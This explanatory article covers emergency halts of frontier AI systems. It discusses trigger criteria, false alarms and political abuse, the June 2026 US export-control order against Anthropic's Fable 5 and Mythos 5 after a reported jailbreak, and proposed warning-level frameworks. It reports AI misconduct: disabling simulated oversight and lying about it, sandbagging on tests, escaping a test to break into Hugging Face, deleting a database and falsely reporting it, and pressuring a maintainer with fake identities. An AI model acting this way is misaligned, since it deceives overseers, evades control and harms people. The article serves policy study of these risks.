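# When to order an emergency halt of AI systems: trigger criteria, false alarms and abuse of the power

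## What an emergency AI halt is and how it can go wrong

An emergency halt is an order or decision to stop one or more widely used AI systems at short notice because of suspected danger. Most proposals for such halts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People rely on these models for everyday work and other companies build products on them, so a halt affects far more than the firm that made the model. A halt's trigger is the observation or finding that permits or requires it.

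An emergency halt differs from ordinary regulation because somebody has to act before the facts are established, on evidence that people have had little time to check. Unlike a planned slowdown, it also takes something away from people who are already using a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay took nothing away from anyone using a model at the time.

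### Three scales

In the smallest kind of halt, a developer withdraws one of its own models. The company already has the logs, needs nobody's permission, and may be able to move customers to an older version while it investigates. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company can switch the model back on.

When a government orders a halt to one company's models, officials make the decision and the company carries it out, though the company usually knows far more about what happened and has good reason to object. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let state officials order a shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would allow steps ranging from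 disabling a single capability to a complete shutdown, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

Stopping many systems across a society is a much larger task. No single firm can do it, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, therefore focus mainly on hardware. Governments would track advanced AI chips and monitor or shut down the datacentres that hold them. They conclude that most plans for a coordinated halt rely on some tools that do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out escalating responses to an AI system that actively resists control. They start with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then move to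 shutting down networks and denying computing power, and end with cutting electricity and industrial production. A halt at that final stage would itself be a catastrophe, which Gruetzemacher would accept only to prevent something worse. A warning strong enough to justify withdrawing one model could therefore be far too weak to justify cutting off a region's electricity.

### Loss of control

The danger behind many of these proposals is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines this as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems have come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly" or impossible.

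Both parts matter, because a model that breaks out of a test and stops when an engineer cuts its access has misbehaved, perhaps alarmingly, but control was easy to regain. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold for a real loss of control: systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to make financial transactions. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems were not capable enough. They report wide disagreement about the future. Some experts consider the scenario implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as extreme as human extinction.

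*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold, under which loss of control begins once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That definition suits a study of early signs, but it would cause problems as grounds for a halt because it covers a lot of erratic behaviour that a developer could end by switching off a server.

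Gruetzemacher, who adopts the strict definition, points out that response plans make sense only when regaining control is "extremely costly"; if it is impossible, only earlier prevention would have helped. A halt is useful only while somebody can still carry it out. The trigger therefore has to be a sign that loss of control is coming or has begun, so whoever orders the halt is acting on a forecast.

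A halt can also counter other dangers. For example, criminals or a hostile state might use an obedient model to attack a power grid, and withdrawing the model might stop them.

### Four outcomes and a fifth failure

Suppose a warning arrives. The danger is either real or not, and the authority either halts the system or leaves it running.

| Outcome | Danger | Decision | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
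| Justified halt | Real | Halt in time | Users, dependent businesses and the developer lose the service; the public escapes the harm |
| False alarm | Not real | Halt | The same users and firms lose the service for nothing; officials lose credibility |
| Miss | Real | No halt, or one that comes too late | The public, including people who never used the system |
| Correct restraint | Not real | No halt | Almost nobody, apart from those who pay for the investigation |

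An official will rarely be able to tell these outcomes apart so clearly. After either a justified halt or a false alarm, no disaster happens, and the public sees an interrupted service and a government that claims to have prevented one. Restraint is also hard to judge, because a quiet week may mean that the danger was imaginary or that it has yet to surface. Even a miss may be hard to recognise. Uuk and colleagues caution that people might be unable to detect the most severe incidents or trace them to an AI system.

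People harmed by a mistaken halt can complain more easily than people harmed by a failure to order a necessary one. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, so mistakenly halting a popular model would harm a great many people. Most would lose little, but all would know about it within the hour. The people whom a failure to halt would hurt cannot know in advance who they are. This usually pushes officials towards waiting, though a recent disaster would push them strongly towards ordering a halt.

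The table sorts decisions by whether the danger was real, so it doesn't show whether officials ordered a halt for the reason they stated. A government could cite safety when it wants to silence a chatbot that embarrasses it, punish a company that has refused it something, or help a competitor. If a real danger happens to be present, even a dishonest halt will look justified. A dishonest halt first harms the company and its users, and later harms everyone, because people who remember it will be less inclined to trust the next honest order. Restraint can also be dishonest, as when officials spare a favoured firm and call the evidence weak.

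In a halt on a pretext, the officials are insincere, though the evidence may be sound. This differs from an induced shutdown, in which an attacker causes the halt by fabricating or provoking warning signs, and officials who may be entirely sincere act on false evidence.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason magazine that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). But he gives a milder example, in which companies might meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. He is predicting clumsy government more than giving evidence of political abuse.

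### Why AI warnings are ambiguous

Nobody knows how often a warning about loss of control would be right, whereas fire services know roughly how often an alarm means a fire. Loss of control in the strict sense remains hypothetical, so there is no record from which to estimate a base rate, meaning how often it occurs in a given period before any warning is considered. Assessments have to rely on laboratory studies instead. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 of them, covering eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new machines). They asked whether each study's test measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would carry over to real use. Overall, they rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and is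 not an estimate of probability.

None of the studies scored high on how well its results carry over to real use. Only two covered autonomous replication, and they had opposite results. The models studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings are of little use to an official judging the systems of late 2026. Newer experiments may not solve this problem. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could be realistic enough to be conclusive.

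Specialists can also disagree about whether models have a given property. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably, meaning they can use information about themselves and their circumstances, including the fact that they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rate the same property "weakly implausible", partly because the studies supporting it could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. Even solid findings tend to concern only one capability at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes existing results as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that a current system could cause full loss of control. An official may therefore be certain that a model can perform one of the many steps that loss of control would require, without knowing whether it can perform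 the others.

Developers hold most of the evidence, so a government that wants to check a warning will often have to ask the company it may be about to shut down. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection depends on developers' testing before release and monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Outside auditors can help only to a limited extent. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported.

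The log of a safety test can look like an emergency to someone who doesn't know the context, because researchers design some tests to draw out dangerous behaviour. In one set of experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. A test can also become a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models left an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) said the models "went rogue", while Thierer described a system that did what someone had directed it to do.

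Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and an authority that relies on it risks failing to order a halt when one is needed.

Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, for instance when many AI systems interact and compete for resources. California's experts recommended cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, but even 48 hours could be far too long for such an event. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls and on the emergency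 shutdown of a nuclear reactor. These would act faster than people, but they would trip on whatever signal their designers chose. With no one checking whether the signal came from a test, some of the halts would be false alarms.

Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which early action may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. In an emergency, that choice has to be made within hours or days. There was little agreed guidance on how to make it in July 2025, when Somani and colleagues surveyed the field and found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

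### How things stood in late 2026

By then, the California governor's office was citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to a statement carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The office was arguing for new powers, and its statement didn't say how serious each incident was. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Other members of Congress had published an outline of a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, criticised that phrase for leaving open what evidence would satisfy it.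 Newsom wanted California's legislature to pass his version within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. None of these proposals was law yet, but the federal government had already issued one order, which took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

That order is the natural place to begin because it is a real one. Anyone who receives a new warning then has to work through several questions in sequence, because each answer feeds the next. The decision-maker has to work out what the warning signs prove, and then whether an AI system acted on its own or whether a human user, a badly set-up test or an ordinary fault caused them. Somebody may have fabricated the warning, or a rival who stands to gain may have raised it. The next step is to estimate the harm a halt would do. That estimate is needed to set the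 halt threshold, the probability of real danger above which a halt should do more good than harm. Lawmakers must turn that threshold into a legal trigger and a standard of proof, and keep the resulting power from being used for censorship or political control. Some halts will be mistakes however careful everyone is, so officials will also have to persuade people to believe the next warning.

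## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant partly to keep the public from using that ability. The US government stepped in because it believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, so the suspected danger was misuse rather than loss of control.

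### From release to return

The US and the UK had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company had told officials the planned release date several times and they had not objected. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon contacted senior officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found.

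Accounts of the next 24 hours conflict. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico, puts the effort at about 24 hours and lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those involved. The 90-minute deadline could have come at the end of those talks. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the deadline, which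 is hard to reconcile with a day of talks about one.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for every customer. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

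Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work on the problem with several agencies. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access to Mythos 5 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

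### Amazon's part

Anthropic confirms that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. Gold (2026) adds in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN had identified Amazon as the "trusted partner" to which the government attributed the finding.

Only unnamed sources describe how the finding got from Amazon to the White House. One source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials. Another source, in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), said Bessent was the first official to hear about it. Axios counted at least five other companies that called the administration on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

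It is also unclear whether Amazon or the government started the exchange. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, which would mean Amazon had not volunteered a complaint. Amazon's spokesperson did not settle the question, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, but it also develops competing models. A shutdown could therefore hurt its investment and help its own models. None of these reports contains evidence that Amazon acted for commercial advantage. Amazon later joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A later section discusses how far to discount a warning from a company in that position.

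### What the government knew, and what it disclosed

Officials disclosed very little. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one potential jailbreak. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Commerce had not explained in it which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

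Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

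Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison. Some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, more than 100 security experts and technology executives asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls, arguing that other models could find flaws just as well and that the order deprived defenders of their best tools.

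The government's position was more reasonable than its critics tended to allow. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic had measured what this jailbreak let through, while the official was concerned with what the safeguards still blocked. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same gap in GPT-5.5's, because an attacker who widened it would reach a more dangerous ability. On that view, the comparison with weaker models doesn't settle the matter. But the argument needs some evidence that the gap could widen, and officials gave the public none while the models were offline.

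They may have had such evidence in private. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent that the issue needed attention, but did not specify whether this was before or after the order. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA), as well as Amazon, had raised concerns. The most serious claim came from unnamed sources, who told Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

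Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's account, Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. An executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary government review of new models, and officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the clearinghouse for that review existed.

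### The terms of restoration

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June, which Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. The company promised to give designated agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

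Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in a newsletter whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

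The two sides describe the technical review differently. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since even very strong safeguards can fall short of what an agency wants for this model.

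Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the review the White House set up on 2 June was voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of vetted partners. A person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

### The legal instrument and the standard of proof

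Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

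The government most likely chose export controls because it had no better way to get a model withdrawn within hours. The executive order had created only a voluntary process. Senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, is harsher and calls them "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Their use here was open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. The section on legal triggers discusses whether export control law can serve as a general power to halt AI systems.

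The standard of proof, as far as anyone can identify one, was very low. Lutnick cited a rule that lets the department demand a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. He also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies. The risk test sets no minimum probability, and officials do not have to show that anyone has misused the product. They also did not have to put their evidence to Anthropic before acting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of his argument, mainly criticises the US for having no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use this power.

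Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company objected to treating one narrow jailbreak as enough for a recall. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, in which case no developer could release a new model under that standard. An official could reply that the standard applies only to models as capable as Mythos, but no published rule contained that limit.

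The one customer lawsuit that followed ended without a ruling on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order, then dropped the case once access returned.

### An order wider than its wording

The rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries. His order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, and in practice it cut off Americans as well. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation complained to Reuters that the order even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals in the UK had been using Fable 5. Anthropic said it had deployed the model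 to hundreds of millions of people.

This breadth was deliberate, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The official said that Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and told him the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the restriction on foreign nationals was a legal route to a full recall, and anyone who read only the order would have misjudged the government's aim.

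### Was it a false alarm?

Whether the order was a false alarm depends on which danger officials had in mind. If they feared that the reported jailbreak itself gave attackers a new ability, the public evidence strongly suggests a false alarm, because weaker models that anyone could use did the same work. If they feared that the jailbreak was a first step towards Mythos's full abilities, or were worried about the suspected Chinese use, the public evidence doesn't show whether the fear was justified. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* calls it "almost impossible to know from the outside" which side was right.

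The way the halt ended weakly suggests that the fear was narrow or had faded. The one fix Anthropic described in detail targeted the reported technique, and it would have been a poor reason to lift the controls if officials had found a general way around the safeguards. But the official who described the review also mentioned other, unspecified fixes, and some of those may have addressed a broader problem.

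Politics might also explain the order. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

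A short halt would have been defensible even if the danger later proved unreal. On that Friday, officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well, and a developer that, by the officials' account, would not pause. The full 18-day suspension is harder to defend, because Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and checking that claim should not have taken weeks. Unless the government's own tests turned up something worse, most of the suspension looks unnecessary. If the government published the dated results of those tests, the public could see whether officials had tried the same tasks on weaker models before they sent the letter.

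## Choosing the warning signs and reading what they prove

Anthropic had no published list of the events that would bring an order like the one it received in June 2026. With such a list, developers know in advance what to report, and officials can argue about the evidence before a crisis. For each trigger, officials must decide what has to be observed, who can observe it, and what they must then do. They also need to know how often the same sign appears when nothing is wrong. How much an alarm proves depends largely on that rate, but researchers who propose such lists have written little about it.

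### Triggers that wait for harm and triggers that don't

Some triggers require confirmed harm, so nobody acts until a person has died, been injured or lost property. Officials can defend these triggers easily because a court can check the harm, and false alarms are rare. But they come too late for some dangers. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On their reading, California's existing law on frontier models, SB 53, treats the theft as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see that somebody has copied the weights but not what the thief then does with them on other people's computers, and the victims don't know where the harm came from. By the time anyone connects the harm to the theft, nobody can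 get the copies back.

Public health has a model for triggers that fire before any harm. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) immediately of a single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. WHO says the rule applies "irrespective of the context in which it occurs", so officials don't wait for a second patient or debate whether the first will infect anyone. Countries always assess cases of other epidemic-prone diseases, such as Ebola, but report them only if they meet set criteria.

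Gomez and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They would escalate at once if a model helped somebody work towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights left the developer's hands, or if the developer lost control of it. They argue that acting before harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger developing and the damage it causes.

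The WHO's smallpox rule is a weaker analogy for halting AI systems. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and the disease no longer circulates, so one confirmed case is close to proof of an emergency. No laboratory test can confirm that a developer has lost control of a model, and officials usually won't know whether severe harm is likely. The WHO rule also does little harm when it misfires, because it requires a government to report the case but doesn't close airports. Automatic triggers for AI are therefore easiest to justify when they compel a report and an investigation. An automatic halt based on the same warning sign would need much stronger evidence.

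Officials could also act before any incident, based on what a model can do. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests combining tests for dangerous capabilities with thresholds and safety measures prepared in advance. But a model's abilities usually change little from one week to the next, so crossing a capability threshold shows only that an emergency has become possible. That is a good reason to delay a release or watch a model more closely, but not to suddenly withdraw a model that people have used safely for months.

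### Five levels of warning

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, borrows a method that US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours analysts decide in advance to look for, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

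The three researchers list seven indicators. Five are scheming (pursuing other goals while appearing obedient), deception, manipulation of people, self-preservation (such as resisting a shutdown) and acquiring resources without permission. The other two, goal misgeneralisation and drift, can arise without anything resembling hostility. In goal misgeneralisation, a model has learned the wrong goal in training and pursues it competently. Drift is a gradual decline in safe behaviour while a model is in use. They then grade the evidence, starting from a baseline of Level 0.

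| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
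| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

The important step for a halt is from Level 3 to Level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the difference is whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. An authority that waited for Level 4 might therefore order a halt that nobody could fully carry out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not tie a halt to any level.

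The wording of the Level 4 description would cause trouble if a government used it, because it can be read as requiring either any one of its items or all of them together. In one of their own examples, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the deletion could not be undone. They link this case to the indicators for deception, self-preservation and scheming. If any one item is enough, an isolated accident with one database counts as a severe warning. If all the items are required, the case falls well short, because such incidents were not widespread.

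The same difficulty arose in August 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. They included the Hugging Face break-in and a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In that case, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The paper links the case to unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation, again three indicators at once. Itgives the incidents Level 2 because they had reached real systems and shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

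Level 2 seems sensible, since nobody lost control in the strict sense. But a government lawyer could have used the same text to argue for Level 4, and a developer's lawyer could have argued for Level 1 because every incident began in a test.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead grades events by severity and persistence, from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. Those measures are better for deciding on a halt, because stopping a system is worth the disruption only if the problem is serious and would otherwise continue.

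### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on documented cases. They wanted to know when an incident needs an international response, which is a different question from when it needs a halt. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Causation: did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude this area, as they may for military uses?
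3. Immediate escalation: did the incident involve weapons assistance, the loss of model weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Pattern: does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Harm: what kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic, the top two grades on a five-grade scale?
6. Spread: does containing it require countries to cooperate?
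7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discards it. Gomez and colleagues reached these results:

| Incident | Result |
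|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used Grok's image generator to make sexualised images without consent, some of minors | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| Chatbot users across several providers suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
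| A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news | Escalate |
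| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation in AI training material | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, serious incidents in which AI had an identifiable role, such as the espionage campaign, but the results are less helpful for deciding when to order a halt. Halting a model would be an odd response to Russian disinformation, since the people behind it could move to another model. The only case that Gomez and colleagues classify as loss of control, the agent that targeted a maintainer, led to an alert. An authority could use their list for immediate escalation, but it shouldn't treat every escalation as a reason to order a halt.

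Their treatment of the ricin plot is also risky. In the first hours of an emergency, officials often won't know whether AI played a part, so an assessor who discards unconfirmed cases could miss a real danger. It would be safer to keep such cases open while someone investigates.

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead authorities to overlook incidents. Two of these are requiring confirmed harm, as in the stolen-weights example, and judging each incident alone. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One such image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but millions of them together rate 4 or 5. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance, known as DORA, already require firms to add up incidents with the same root cause.

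Some legal thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. The EU AI Act counts certain infringements of fundamental-rights obligations as serious incidents, but an engineer can't detect such an infringement from a server log. SB 53 sets clear thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but a breach that did real psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both. Gomez and colleagues point to DORA's more graduated measures, such as whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or lasts longer than 24 hours.

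Rules written for single events don't suit harm that has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would fire permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for an abnormal change instead, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. That requires a baseline, and they acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish one.

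Ten incidents are a small sample, and the researchers were scoring their own criteria. Some results also depended on judgement. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were both escalated, although neither reached the severe grade in any single category. The bigger gap for anyone planning halts is that the test checked for missed incidents but not for false alarms. Nobody ran the criteria on thousands of ordinary events to see how many would have been escalated unnecessarily.

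### No agreed threshold for an emergency

In a July 2025 study for RAND, a US research organisation, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds and no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards might interact with those capabilities, or which warning signs were best. Companies' safety frameworks also had no consistent approach to escalation. The researchers recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols.

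The Institute's levels and the eight criteria came later, but both are researchers' proposals, not agreed standards. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework matches responses to classes of incident but leaves out detection and verification, which Gruetzemacher named as one of its most obvious limitations. An official could have a detailed list of responses and still lack an agreed way of knowing when to use them.

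### What one alarm proves

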